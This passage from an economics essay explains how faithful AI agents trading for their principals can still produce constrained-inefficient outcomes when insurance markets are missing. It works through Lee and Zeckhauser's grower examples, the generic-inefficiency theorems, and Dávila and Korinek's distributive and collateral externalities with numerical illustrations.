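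We can infer little about any real market from these sizes, because Lee and Zeckhauser wanted to show that the waste can exist and picked yields and tastes that made it easy to calculate. The result depends heavily on tastes, which determine how far prices move when a harvest fails. With the square-root utility, cutting the supply of wheat relative to beans to a quarter only doubles the relative price of wheat, so wheat growers still lose in a bad year. If the price quadrupled instead, the value of the wheat harvest relative to the bean harvest would stay the same, and prices alone would share the risk completely. Economists call this case a unit elasticity of substitution. Berka, Crucini and Wang (2012), in *International risk sharing and commodity prices*, attribute the best-known version of the result to Cole and Obstfeld, who showed in 1991 that countries specialising in different goods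 might in this case need no other arrangement for sharing risk.

In *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium* (1982), Joseph Stiglitz found the same exception for investors who buy shares in firms. He considered people who have identical tastes and buy goods in the same proportions as they grow richer. Their market can be efficient for every technology only if price elasticities equal one or everybody is equally averse to risk. The growers are equally averse to risk, but their market is still inefficient because each grower is stuck with her own farm. Stiglitz's investors can all buy shares in the same firms, and those who are equally averse to risk have no reason to hold different portfolios.

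Removing price swings can do harm if they partly serve as insurance. *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices* (Newbery and Stiglitz, 1982) derives conditions under which stabilising a commodity's price leaves both producers and consumers worse off. *Pareto Inferior Trade* (Newbery and Stiglitz, 1984) shows that opening trade between two risky economies without insurance can leave everyone worse off than no trade at all. A farmer whose poor harvest no longer raises the local price has lost a form of protection. This qualifies Hadfield and Koh's expectation that AI agents will bring markets closer to the ideal by cutting the frictions of trade, because easier trade in goods may not be an improvement without better insurance.

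### When everyone should take less risk

Lee and Zeckhauser's second example shows that uninsured people are not always too cautious, so a regulator cannot assume that they should be pushed to take more risk. Wheat now yields 1 unit from either kind of seed in the year that suits that seed, so a = (1, 1). Beans yield 8 units from dry-year seed and 1 from wet-year seed, so b = (8, 1). Everything else is as before.

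Both groups now do worse in a wet year. At the market equilibrium, wheat growers have a utility of 1.685 in a dry year and 0.732 in a wet one, while bean growers have 2.952 and 0.641. Lee and Zeckhauser's diagram marks a better point, where both groups shift some land into wet-year seed. The second row below gives the utilities at that point, calculated from the two dry-year harvests they report for it. The last row shows what happens if only the wheat growers shift land.

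| | Wheat harvest (dry, wet) | Bean harvest (dry, wet) | Wheat growers' expected utility | Bean growers' expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | 0.6972, 0.3028 | 6.5728, 0.1784 | 1.2081 | 1.7964 |
| Lee and Zeckhauser's better point | 0.6179, 0.3821 | 6.5596, 0.1800 | 1.2124 | 1.7965 |
| Only the wheat growers move | 0.6179, 0.3821 | 6.5728, 0.1784 | 1.2123 | 1.7967 |

The paper's text describes the better point as less risky for both groups, but the caption under the diagram calls it "more risky". The text is right, because both groups' harvests and utilities become more even between the two years. A wheat grower's utilities become 1.622 and 0.803, and a bean grower's become 2.928 and 0.665.

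Nearly all of the improvement comes from the wheat growers, who give up only 1 unit in a dry year for each unit they add in a wet year, whereas bean growers would have to give up 8. When wheat growers shift production to wet years, wheat gets cheaper in wet years and more expensive in dry years. A bean grower values an extra unit of wheat twice as much in a wet year as in a dry year, so she gains overall from these price changes. A wheat grower values it equally in both, and she gains because the higher price for her large dry-year sales outweighs the lower price in wet years.

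As before, the agents have no individual incentive to adopt the joint plan or keep to it. A wheat grower who makes the change alone lowers her payoff from 1.2081 to 1.2039. If the others have adopted the plan, she can get 1.2191 by abandoning it, compared with 1.2124 by staying.

Lee and Zeckhauser suggest that people usually put too many resources into "their state of relative deprivation". The deprivation need only be relative. In the first example, wheat growers overprepare for wet years, when they are poorer than bean growers. In the second, they overprepare for dry years, when they do well but bean growers do far better. An agent's principal can be well off in a state and still value extra money there, relative to extra money in the other state, more than the other group does.

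The paper draws a tentative lesson about taxes from this. A strongly progressive income tax takes a larger share in good years, so it may push people further towards preparing for their bad ones, and without insurance the opposite policy might be better. But the paper also notes that progressive taxes can be seen as a substitute for the missing insurance. The example contains no taxes, so it cannot show which of these effects is larger.

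### All in the same boat

Both examples need two groups with different prospects. Lee and Zeckhauser note that no such example exists if people are "all in the same boat", meaning that everyone faces the same opportunities. People who produce different goods can also be in the same boat if their tastes are symmetrical and their fortunes rise and fall together.

A small change to the first example shows why. Give beans the same yields as wheat, 2 in a dry year and 1 in a wet year. The two harvests are always equal, a unit of beans always trades for a unit of wheat, and everyone plants two-thirds of the land with dry-year seed. Utility is 1.633 in a dry year and 0.816 in a wet one, a wider swing than any grower faced in the first example. Yet no joint plan would make everyone better off, and an insurance market would make no difference, because all the growers are short of food at the same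 time.

Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues (1990), in *Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete*, cite Lee and Zeckhauser's example as an early case of an inefficiency they prove is typical of stock markets. They also list the conditions under which price effects cause no inefficiency. One is that everybody places the same relative values on money in different states, as wheat and bean growers do once their yields match. Another is that nobody trades, as in an economy of identical people who produce the same things. A third is that each state has only one good, so no relative price can change.

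*Optimal Commodity Stock-Piling Rules* (Newbery and Stiglitz, 1982) adds the case of people who do not mind risk, agree on the correct odds and can borrow freely, and so would have no use for insurance even if it existed. A large company with many lines of business may come close to this, but it would have to be indifferent to risky prices as well as to risky income.

If AI agents' principals are all in the same position, similar behaviour by their agents is not evidence of this kind of waste. An outsider might think that a thousand identical shops all keep too little cash for a recession. Lee and Zeckhauser reject the claim that people in this position would all gain by jointly saving more, at least if the only reason is that insurance is missing. Each shop's agent has already weighed the recession as its principal would, and because the shops are identical, no price change can move money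 from shops that need it less to shops that need it more.

Principals are in the same position, however, only if they own similar things and have similar luck. Using the same AI model or starting with the same opportunities isn't enough. The savers who all saved too much were identical when they made their choices, and the inefficiency arose because a later draw gave some of them more labour to sell than others. Lee and Zeckhauser expect the problem to be worst when people face "personal fates" unrelated to the economy, the weather or war.

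The haulage firms fail the test because a slump forces some to sell trucks while others have the cash to buy them. Even if a slump hit every firm equally hard, the exception would cover only the harm from missing insurance, not the collateral externalities that Dávila and Korinek treat separately. A fall in truck prices can tighten the borrowing limits of a thousand identical firms at once.

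## The general result for incomplete markets

Lee and Zeckhauser's example shows that faithful agents can leave everyone worse off than necessary, but not how common this is. Economists took about twenty years to prove that this outcome is typical when insurance is missing and people trade several goods. The proof's most troublesome condition limits how many different people trade.

### One good and several goods

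The first general result came in 1967, when Peter Diamond studied an economy with one good, a riskless bond, and shares in fewer firms than there are states. He found that a planner limited to the same bond and shares could not improve on the market outcome. This comparison was the origin of constrained efficiency.

Diamond assumed that when a firm invests more, its output rises by the same percentage in every state. Such a farm can expand and harvest 10% more in both dry and wet years, but it can't give up part of its dry-year harvest for a larger wet-year one, as the growers could by changing seed. Its share price is then enough to value any plan it might adopt. Jacques Drèze dropped Diamond's assumption in 1974. Shareholders without insurance may then disagree about the best plan, and Drèze proposed that firms average their valuations in proportion to their shares. Magill and Quinzii recount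 in *Incomplete Markets* that he found examples, still with one good, in which the resulting market is not constrained efficient. Small changes to portfolios and production plans cannot improve on it, but larger ones can.

Diamond's result also relies on there being only one good. If that good is bread, money in any state is just bread, and once the state arrives people have nothing left to trade. A planner who reassigns shares then moves bread from some people to others without changing any relative price. The example of the savers who all saved too much is not a one-good case, because although they ate only one good, they also sold labour, and the wage is a relative price.

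Joseph Stiglitz added a second good in 1982. In his model, one firm makes a good with risky output, another makes a different good with certain output, and people decide how much risk to bear by dividing their savings between the two firms. The planner can choose everyone's investments but must then let people trade the two goods at market-clearing prices. Stiglitz compared the conditions for the planner's best choice with those for a market equilibrium and concluded that they coincide only in exceptional cases. He suspected that the same was true in general but had examined only one simple model.

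### The theorems of 1986 and 1990

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved the general result in 1986 for an economy without production. Their proof was brief, and Jiménez-Martínez filled in the missing steps and spelled out the assumptions in *Notes on the Constrained Suboptimality Result* (2009). In 1990 Geanakoplos and colleagues extended the result to economies with firms that invest. The table uses G for the number of goods and S for the number of possible states next year.

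| | 1986 theorem | 1990 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Who trades | People, who trade assets and later goods | People and firms that invest |
| Goods in each state | At least two | At least two |
| Assets | At least two but fewer than S, all paying in the same good | Shares in the firms, with fewer firms than states |
| Number of people | More than 2(G − 1) and at most (G − 1)(S − 1) | At least two; people and firms together number at most S + 1 |
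| What the planner may change | Who holds which assets | Who holds which shares, what firms invest, and payments between people today |
| Market is constrained inefficient for | Almost all endowments and utility functions | Almost all endowments of people and firms |

Both theorems also assume smooth preferences and traders who take prices as given. The 1990 theorem requires at least one firm that has Diamond's form of risk, or one that uses or makes every good at every date and in every state. If all the firms have Diamond's form of risk, the theorem holds without an upper limit on the number of people. That case is closest to Diamond's own model, and having a second good is enough to reverse his conclusion.

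The planner in these theorems acts only before anyone knows which state of the world will occur, and can't set later prices, hand out goods in a slump or create the missing insurance. In the original 1986 version, people must also pay for any assets the planner assigns them, at the same prices for everyone.

People also can't trade the assets again once the planner has reassigned them. *Constrained Inefficiency in GEI* (Tirelli, 2005) explains that without this restriction, anyone who expected prices to stay as they were would trade straight back to her original portfolio, because it would still be the best one for her. Faithful agents would do the same for their principals, probably within seconds.

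### Why the price effects do not cancel

Geanakoplos and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an entrepreneur and a worker. The figures here come from putting particular values into their formulas, and the names of the goods are invented.

The entrepreneur owns a firm that makes cloth. Each unit she invests today yields 3 units of cloth next year in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2. The two states are equally likely, and she invests 2,000 units. The worker will have 2,000 units of grain in state 1 and 1,000 in state 2. Grain and cloth trade one for one in both states, and the entrepreneur buys 1,000 units of grain from the worker in state 1 and 500 in state 2. Cloth serves as money next year, and the only asset is shares in the firm.

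The entrepreneur values a unit of cloth in either state at 0.25 today. The worker values it at 0.20 in state 1 and 0.40 in state 2, when he has less to sell. But one more unit of investment in the firm is worth 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1 to her and 3 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.40 = 1 to him, which equals its cost. Neither wants to buy or sell shares, and she has no reason to invest more or less.

Trading an asset leads people to agree on what that asset is worth, but not necessarily on what money is worth in each state. With J independent assets and S states, people agree on the values of the J assets, but their values for money in each state can still differ in S − J independent ways. Both proofs show that these differences almost always exist. One person's values for money can change without changing what any asset is worth to her, so trading assets doesn't bring them back in line with other people's.

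Suppose the entrepreneur invests 1% more. Cloth is then 1% more plentiful in both states, and the price of grain rises from 1 to 1.01. She pays the worker 10 more for grain in state 1 and 5 more in state 2. The extra investment has a negligible direct effect on her, because she was already investing the best amount for herself. The price change costs her 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.75 in today's money, and the worker gains 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 5 = 4.00. If he pays her 3.90 today, both are better off.

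They could not have made this deal through the stock market. Shares in the firm pay three times as much in state 1 as in state 2, whereas the rise in the grain price gives the worker only twice as much. He wants income that is less concentrated in state 1, but shares pay in the same three-to-one ratio however many he holds. Together, the price change and his payment today have the same effect as a contract that nobody sells.

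For a whole economy, the earlier formula for the total effect of a change in truck prices extends to every good g and state s:

−Σₛ Σ_g dp_sg · Σᵢ m_is z_isg,

where z_isg is how much of good g person i buys in state s. As before, the inner sum is zero if everyone has the same m in each state. Otherwise it is zero for every good and state only by coincidence, and a small change in what people own at the start removes the coincidence. A planner who finds that a price change lowers the total can aim for the opposite change.

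The planner must also be able to change prices. In the 1986 theorem, reassigning assets changes prices only if people differ in how they spend extra money. The entrepreneur and the worker each spend half their money on cloth and half on grain, so moving shares from one to the other would not change prices. The 1986 theorem therefore has to allow for small changes in tastes as well as endowments. Investment changes the supply of goods whatever people's tastes, so Geanakoplos and colleagues can take tastes as given.

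If the planner can make payments today, the total need only be positive, since the winners can compensate the losers. Without such payments the proof is harder, because reassigning assets must by itself make every person better off. In Jiménez-Martínez's version, one person gives some of one asset to each of the others, and some of a second asset to one of them. With n people, this makes n separate adjustments. The proof shows that the resulting price changes can typically raise or lower each person's welfare in any combination, including raising everyone's. This would be impossible with too few relative prices, so the theorem limits the number of people.

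Geanakoplos and colleagues conclude from their version that a firm that takes prices as given serves its shareholders correctly, but its investment also affects its customers through prices. With complete markets this effect on customers cancels out and the firm can ignore it. With incomplete markets the interests of shareholders and customers generally conflict, even though the firm has no market power. The same would be true if a faithful AI agent made the firm's investments.

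### What "generic" means

The entrepreneur and the worker also show what "almost all" covers. Let a be the worker's grain in state 1 divided by his grain in state 2, and b the firm's yield in state 1 divided by its yield in state 2. Here a = 2 and b = 3. One more unit of investment changes total welfare by

(b − a)(a − 1) / [4(1 + b)(a + b)],

which is 0.0125 with these numbers.

This is zero in two cases. If a = 1, the worker has the same amount of grain in both states. He and the entrepreneur then place the same value on money in each state, and the outcome is fully efficient. If a = b, the change in the grain price pays him in the same proportions as a share in the firm, so it gives him nothing he couldn't already buy. On a chart of a against b, these cases form two lines. A point picked at random will almost certainly miss both, and any point off the lines stays off them after a small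 enough move. *Notes on the Suboptimality Result* (Jimenez-Martinez, 2007) defines a generic set of economies in this way, as an open set of full measure.

A generic inefficiency can be tiny. If a were 1.01 instead of 2, the market would still count as inefficient, but an extra unit of investment would raise welfare only about a fortieth as much. Geanakoplos and colleagues wrote that the case for government action depends on how large the distortions are in practice, but they did not estimate their size.

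Real economies are not drawn at random, either. A worker on a fixed salary may well have *a* close to 1 because his employer has agreed to bear the risk. Such a case is mathematically exceptional, but it may be common because people deliberately arrange it. The theorems establish that inefficiency does not depend on specially chosen numbers, but finding out whether it matters in a particular market requires measuring it there.

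### How many different people trade

The 1986 theorem limits the number of people in the economy. With two goods and ten states, it covers economies of three to nine people. To cover 400 haulage firms with different circumstances, it would need at least 401 states. This limit is awkward, since people take prices as given because there are many of them. Jimenez-Martinez calls it controversial for this reason.

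The limit matters less if traders fall into a few types. Mendolicchio and Pietra (2019), in *A re-examination of constrained Pareto inefficiency in economies with incomplete markets*, point out that if a market is inefficient with one person of each type, it remains inefficient with a thousand of each, even if the thousand differ slightly. There were only two types of grower, so the number of growers made no difference. Four hundred haulage firms might reasonably fall into a handful of types.

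Citanna, Kajii and Villanacci (1998), in *Constrained suboptimality in incomplete markets*, proved generic inefficiency without this limit, for any finite number of households, by letting the planner transfer some goods between people as well as reassign assets. They also considered a planner who leaves the asset markets open and only makes transfers in a few goods. Everyone foresees the transfers and can trade assets in response, but the policy still typically works. Unlike a reassigned portfolio, a transfer changes people's wealth, so they can't undo it by trading back.

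Mendolicchio and Pietra studied markets with many different people in which the planner can only reassign assets. People pay the market price for any assets they receive, so the planner cannot also use reassignments to compensate them. They found that some of these markets are constrained inefficient and others are constrained efficient, and that both results survive any small change in endowments and tastes, so neither is generic.

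Some change in prices will usually help everyone when there are few people, but when people outnumber relative prices, every possible change may hurt somebody. Mendolicchio and Pietra give an example with four people, two goods, one asset and three relative prices, one today and one in each of two states. Reassigning the asset can make all four people better off in one version, but not in another that differs only in what people own at the start. Mendolicchio and Pietra still describe inefficiency as pervasive, because they can find inefficient markets for nearly any set of tastes. But they also mention that Andreu Mas-Colell and Atsushi Kajii found, in unpublished papers, that very large economies with sufficiently varied people are constrained efficient.

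In a market where AI agents act for a great many dissimilar principals, a coordinated change therefore may not help every principal by itself. The general result applies again if the principals who gain can pay those who lose. In the haulage example, the firms that hoped to buy trucks cheaply in the slump were owed such a payment.

### Standards that every market passes

These results depend on what counts as efficient, and some economists have proposed standards by which the same markets are efficient. Under the standard Sanford Grossman suggested in 1977, the planner may also reassign assets, but each person must consume the goods that her new assets deliver and may not sell them, so prices never change. Geanakoplos and colleagues object that every equilibrium is efficient by this standard, even one that everybody likes less than another equilibrium of the same economy. The standard also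 can't help decide whether price effects are wasteful, because it excludes them.

Sabarwal (2003), in *On the Allocative Efficiency of Competitive Prices in Economies with Incomplete Markets*, proposed a different standard, inspired by Maurice Allais and Edmond Malinvaud's work on capital. An outcome is *Allais-Malinvaud efficient* if moving goods between people at any single date and state, with everyone's consumption at all other dates and states held fixed, cannot make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

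Sabarwal proved that every equilibrium of an exchange economy with incomplete markets meets this standard. The proof applies the argument for the first welfare theorem to one date and state at a time. Reassigning assets can't produce an improvement in Sabarwal's sense either. The result holds even when people can go bankrupt.

However, this standard leaves out the benefits of insurance. Suppose two olive growers live on opposite sides of a hill. In a dry year one harvests 10 tonnes and the other nothing, and in a wet year the reverse happens. If they agreed to split every harvest, both would expect to be better off. But whatever the weather, one of them would have to give up 5 tonnes, so the agreement is not an Allais-Malinvaud improvement, and having no insurance counts as efficient.

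Sabarwal acknowledges this limitation and does not recommend the standard as a measure of overall efficiency. He cites Oliver Hart's example of an economy with two equilibria that both meet the standard, even though everyone prefers the same one. The standard is useful for locating the source of inefficiency. It shows that prices allocate goods properly wherever people can trade them against one another, so any inefficiency must come from people's inability to make some trades between dates and states. The standard also applies to ways of allocating goods other than markets, and the proof does not require the smoothness assumptions behind the generic theorems.

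Constrained efficiency is the better test of whether all principals could do better, because principals instruct their agents before knowing the state. A firm that cares about both booms and slumps will accept a loss in one for a large enough gain in the other, and a faithful agent will make that trade whenever the market allows. A standard that doesn't let gains in one state offset losses in another leaves out much of what such an agent is for.

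Sabarwal's practical objection to the planner is harder to answer. He cites later work by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which a planner looking for an improvement must know how each person's demand for every good and asset would respond to prices and incomes that have never occurred. If markets open one after another, as they do in reality, the available information can never disprove a claim that the outcome is already the best possible. Magill and Quinzii largely agree. They write that these theorems used the planner to test the market, not to propose a policy, and that economists have since looked for more realistic policies.

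### What the theorems supply for faithful agents

Of the five premises in the argument about faithful agents, the theorems assume three and supply most of the other two.

The theorems assume that each trader does what is best for herself at given prices, as faithful agents do for their principals by definition, and correctly predicts the prices in every state. Better forecasts therefore wouldn't remove the inefficiency, though economists sometimes describe it as a failure to anticipate price effects. The entrepreneur in the example can know exactly how the grain price depends on total investment and still have no reason to invest more, if she is one of thousands and can't move the price herself. Giving every principal an AI agent that predicts prices perfectly would only bring the market closer to the one in the theorems.

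The third assumption is that some markets are missing, and the theorems don't explain why. Magill and Quinzii regard this as a weakness, since a model that included the reasons might lead to somewhat different conclusions.

With at least two goods, these assumptions imply that principals almost always value money differently across states. This is the first half of the fourth premise. The second half concerns borrowing limits that depend on prices, which the theorems do not include.

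They also supply the fifth premise, that a coordinated change would move prices, but only for an economy as a whole. If everyone's portfolios or investments can change, relative prices will almost always respond. The premise can still fail for a group within the economy, such as the haulage firms.

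## The two channels and the direction of the loss

The theorems on incomplete markets show that price effects rarely cancel, but they don't show whether people borrow and invest too much or too little. They also leave out borrowing limits that depend on prices. Dávila and Korinek address both gaps in a single model, where the direction of the error depends on a few quantities that are measurable in principle. Missing insurance can lead to either too much or too little borrowing and investment, which is discouraging for regulators.

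### Borrowers, lenders and three dates

The model has borrowers, who are good at using some productive asset, and lenders, who are usually worse at it. For example, the borrowers could be haulage firms, the lenders could be cash-rich investors, and the asset could be trucks.

At date 0, firms buy trucks and borrow from investors. At date 1, everyone learns whether freight is in a boom or a slump. Debts fall due, firms and investors trade trucks at a market price q, and firms can take new loans up to a limit. At date 2, the trucks earn money for the last time, firms repay their loans, and everyone spends what is left.

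Two restrictions can make this market inefficient. At date 0, firms may have access only to ordinary loans, so they cannot choose separately how much to owe in a boom and in a slump. At date 1, the limit on new loans may depend on q.

As in the earlier theorems, the planner can use only the existing contracts and acts only at date 0. She decides how much each group spends, invests and promises to repay, and she can arrange payments between the groups. She can therefore change the price of trucks at date 1 only by changing how much money and how many trucks each group brings to the market.

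A firm that chooses its debt ignores its tiny effect on q, and the planner doesn't. The difference between their two calculations gives the tax that would lead firms to choose the planner's amount. For any one state it is

τ = −ΔMRS · D − κ · C.

τ is a tax on money that a firm sets aside for that state. If τ is negative, the firm should get a subsidy for setting money aside or, equivalently, pay a charge on debt due in that state. ΔMRS is the firms' marginal value of money in the state minus the investors'. D is how much a firm gains from price changes when every firm has one more unit of money in the state. κ is the value to a firm today of being able to borrow one more unit at date 1, and C is how far the borrowing limit rises when every firm has one more unit of money.

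The term with D is the distributive externality, and the term with C is the collateral externality. If we leave aside changes in the interest rate, which the full formula treats in the same way as changes in the truck price, each is a product of three factors:

- distributive: ΔMRS × trucks sold per firm × rise in the truck price per extra unit of money
- collateral: κ × rise in the limit per unit of truck price × rise in the truck price per extra unit of money

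### Sellers, buyers and the sign of the distributive effect

This example of the distributive part uses invented numbers. In a slump, two in five haulage firms have to sell a truck, so sales average 0.4 trucks per firm. A unit of money in the slump is worth 0.9 today to the firms and 0.4 to the investors who buy the trucks, a difference of 0.5. If every firm owed 1,000 less in the slump, each truck would sell for 200 more, a price response of 0.2.

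The average firm would then receive 80 more for its trucks. That is worth 72 today to the firms and costs the investors 32, for a net gain of 40 per 1,000 of debt avoided. The formula gives the same answer:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Firms borrow too much, and a 4% charge on debt due in the slump would correct this. A faithful agent leaves out the 40 because its firm alone cannot move the price.

Now suppose the firms are just as short of money, but each buys 0.4 trucks in the slump from investors who want to get rid of them. Sales are then −0.4, and the product is −0.04. The firms borrow too little, because if they all owed less, they would bid up the price of the trucks they want to buy, and the extra money would go to investors who need it less.

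The sign of ΔMRS can change as well, which gives four cases.

| | Firms value money in this state more than investors do | Firms value it less |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sell trucks | Too much borrowing | Too little borrowing |
| Firms buy trucks | Too little borrowing | Too much borrowing |

A firm that is short of money can easily end up buying trucks, as an example in Dávila and Korinek's paper shows. Firms in the example cannot borrow at date 1 and have to balance their books by trading trucks. Suppose firms and investors start with one truck each, and a truck's final earnings are 1 in a firm's hands. If firms are 0.25 short after paying their debts, the paper's formulas give a truck price of 0.375, and each firm sells two-thirds of its truck. If firms instead have 0.25 left over, the price is 0.625 and each buys another 0.4 of a truck. They would buy more if they could, since a truck is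 worth 1 to them.

An extra 0.01 of money for every firm raises the price by 0.005, whether the firms are selling or buying. A selling firm gains about 0.0033 from this, and a buying firm loses 0.002. The firms need money in both cases, and a modest difference in freight earnings determines the direction of the error. If they have to sell, they have also bought too few trucks at date 0, because each extra truck would have brought in some money in the slump. Investors have bought too many. If the firms can buy, all these errors reverse. Dávila and Korinek think such switches are common among market makers and arbitrageurs, who buy when others sell but have to sell themselves if their losses grow large enough.

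The sign can also change when a firm and its lenders value next year's money differently. A young firm that has borrowed all it can may need money now far more than next year, so it values next year's money less than its lenders do. If it will be selling trucks next year, a lower price then, combined with a payment to the firm today, works like the loan it couldn't get. Dávila and Korinek find that such firms invest too little, because more trucks would lower next year's price. Without the payment today, the lower price would hurt the firm. If the firm has more money than it can save, it invests too much.

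With complete insurance, the first factor is zero, so the whole product is zero regardless of how many trucks the firms sell or how far the price falls.

### When a lower price cuts credit

A collateral externality can arise even when buyers and sellers do not differ. Suppose every haulage firm owns one truck, lenders advance half of a truck's market price, and each firm has borrowed the maximum against its truck. Each firm has a faithful agent.

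A bad month leaves every firm 1,000 short. Each agent responds as its firm would want, by spending less and either trying to sell a truck or putting off buying one. If the price of a truck falls by 333, lenders advance each firm 167 less, which leaves it another 167 short. The agents respond again, and the price falls by another 56 and credit by another 28. Each further fall is smaller, and the price ends up 400 lower in total. No agent has made a mistake, and none could have stopped the fall by keeping its firm's truck.

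The same arithmetic works in reverse if every firm enters the bad month owing 1,000 less. The truck price is then 400 higher and each firm can borrow 200 more. If each unit of extra credit is worth 0.3 today, over and above the cost of repaying it, the gain is 60 per 1,000 of debt avoided, or

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

In a distributive externality, one side gains the money that the other loses. When a higher truck price loosens borrowing limits, every firm at its limit gains, and no one has to lose an equal amount in return.

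This is why collateral externalities usually have a predictable sign. The value of a looser limit cannot be negative, the limit rises with the price of the collateral, and truck prices normally rise when truck owners have more money. The product of these three effects is therefore positive, and firms borrow too much. Dávila and Korinek find exceptions to the third condition, but mostly in markets with several possible equilibria, some of them unstable.

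These markets may be more than minor exceptions. *Financial Frictions and Aggregate Instability* (Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé, 2017) studies an economy in which people borrow against a fixed stock of capital and nothing has gone wrong with production. One equilibrium has steady debt and a high price of capital. In another, people expect a low price and cut their debts, which lowers the price as they expected. Debt is lower in the bad equilibrium than in the good one, so any error is too little borrowing. In the paper's example, an initial debt of a quarter of annual output is enough to make such a crisis possible. Dávila and Korinek assume a single equilibrium, which rules out this kind of crisis.

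The two channels can also work against each other. Suppose the truck price responds by 0.4, as in the loop above, and the firms value money in the slump 0.5 more than their trading partners do. If they sell 0.4 trucks each, the distributive part is 0.08 and the other part is 0.06, for a total of 0.14. If they buy 0.4 trucks each, the total is −0.08 + 0.06 = −0.02, so they borrow slightly too little even though their credit depends on the truck price. Dávila and Korinek find both channels in a 2002 model by Gromb and Vayanos, where arbitrageurs take too much risk, or too little if the distributive part dominates.

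Firms can invest too much or too little even when only collateral matters. In a slump, a truck affects its owner's finances through the money it earns or costs and through the credit it supports. If the truck is then worth 60, lenders will advance 30 against it. If it also costs 40 to keep on the road, its owner has 10 less cash, and firms have bought too many trucks. If it costs only 20, its owner has 10 more cash, and firms have bought too few. Firms also borrow too much in the second case, so they must be spending too much of that money on something other than trucks.

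### Fire sales

In the haulage story, firms short of money sell trucks for less than the trucks are worth to them. Dávila and Korinek prove that such fire sales are neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to be inefficient.

They are not sufficient because the sellers may have been able to insure beforehand. In one example, firms can insure against every state at date 0, and at date 1 they can borrow against a truck's future earnings, whatever its current price. A bad enough slump still forces them to sell trucks, the price falls sharply, and the trucks go to people who use them less productively. But because firms and investors were fully insured, the price effects cancel, and a planner limited to the same contracts could not improve on the outcome. Dávila and Korinek think the example describes sophisticated financial firms trading with one another, but not sales to outsiders who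 could not share the risk beforehand.

A fire sale may also be efficient only because a planner has nothing to change in firms' choices at date 0. This happens if firms have borrowed up to a fixed limit and spent everything on trucks.

The inefficiency can arise without a fire sale. The firms in trouble may be buying, as in the example where they borrow too little, or they may not be trading at all. In Dávila and Korinek's collateral example, investors have no use for the asset, so it never changes hands. Its price still falls because owners who are short of money won't pay as much for something that pays off later, and the lower price is enough to reduce how much they can borrow.

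A loop of falling prices and shrinking credit may do little damage in ordinary times. Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé reproduce figures from a 2010 model by Enrique Mendoza in which people borrow against capital. Output has a standard deviation of 3.85% with the borrowing limit and 3.90% without it. The limit binds less than a tenth of the time, and average debt is 10.4% of output with it and 32.6% without it. In Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé's own model, the loop deepens a recession only if the initial loss is large enough to bring people to their borrowing limit. Stable truck prices in normal years would therefore be little evidence of how haulage firms would fare in a severe slump.

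### How far savings are from the optimum

Quantifying these effects requires models with many more dates and people. *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks* (Dávila, Hong and colleagues, 2012) starts from the savers who all saved slightly too much. People in the model can save but cannot insure against low wages or unemployment. The only channel is distributive, and it works through the wage and the return on savings.

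Over two periods everyone gains from saving less, as those savers did, but over a lifetime another effect favors saving more. People with a run of bad luck use up their savings and come to rely on wages, so more total saving would help them by raising the wage and lowering the return on savings.

Dávila and colleagues capture the balance in one term, which the planner adds to each person's benefit from saving:

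Δ = β · f_KK · K · average of [u′(c) · (a/K − e/L)].

K is capital per person, and f_KK is the change in the return on capital when capital increases, which is negative. A person's savings relative to the average are a/K, and the labour she can sell relative to the average is e/L. The weight u′(c) is largest for people who consume least, so the sign depends mainly on them. An unemployed person with 70% of average savings and almost no wages has a bracket of about +0.7, and she wants a higher return and less capital. Someone who works at 60% of the average wage and has a tenth of average savings has a bracket of −0.5, and she wants a lower return and more capital.

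The paper solves the model for three standard sets of assumptions. The capital and output figures below are relative to the output of the same economy with full insurance.

| | Unemployment risk | Earnings risk that produces US-like inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in the market | 3.359 | 4.017 |
| Capital in the constrained optimum | 3.279 | 15.668 |
| Output in the market | 1.047 | 1.353 |
| Output in the constrained optimum | 1.038 | 2.208 |
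| Interest rate in the market | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Interest rate in the constrained optimum | 3.4% | −2.9% |

In the first economy, 5% of people are unemployed and earn almost nothing from work, and unemployment lasts 2.6 years on average. The poorest people there lack wages more than savings, so the market has too much capital, but only by 2.4%.

In the second, earnings take three levels, and the highest is almost 47 times the lowest. The highest earners know their earnings may fall, so they save heavily. The richest 5% hold 53% of the wealth, close to the 58% in US data. The poorest people have jobs but hardly any savings, and the optimum has 3.9 times as much capital as the market. (The paper's text gives 3.65 times, which doesn't match its table.) Wealth inequality hardly changes. The planner has the rich save even more and the poor save less, and the poor gain through higher wages.

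The third economy, where wage risk is milder and symmetrical, also has too little capital, but there the planner has lucky people accumulate wealth without end. Inequality keeps growing, so there is no long-run distribution to compare with the market's.

The fourfold gap is hard to carry over to a real economy. It measures capital in the distant future, which is a poor guide to how much welfare people lose on the way there. Welfare is measured before anyone knows their luck, when everyone is alike, but once people differ in wealth, those who live on their savings would oppose closing the gap. The model also produces inequality through luck alone, and Dávila and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on why the rich save more than the poor.

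*DeepHAM* (2021) solves a version of the model with shocks to the whole economy and finds that the planner does not need to raise capital as much. Poor households save more as a precaution, so they depend less on wages and gain less from a higher wage.

If people face uncertain medical bills instead of uncertain wages, the two-period market is constrained efficient, because a change in wages and returns brings no more income to those with large bills than to those with small ones. If people live for more than two periods, the bills leave some with less wealth than others, and savings are again too low. AI agents that manage savings for millions of households could therefore save too much or too little in total, even if each does what its household wants. Telling which would require knowing whether the worst-off households live mainly on wages or on returns from savings.

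### The price of used machines

The haulage firms would like a higher price for used trucks in a slump, but *Constrained-Efficient Capital Reallocation* (Lanteri and Rampini, 2021) finds that the resale price of equipment is probably too high in normal times.

Their model includes both channels. Firms can buy new machines or cheaper old ones. They cite evidence, some of it on commercial trucks, that firms short of money tend to buy old equipment, while richer firms buy new equipment and later sell it. A higher resale price helps firms that borrow against their machines, but it takes money from the firms that need it most, because they are the ones buying old machines.

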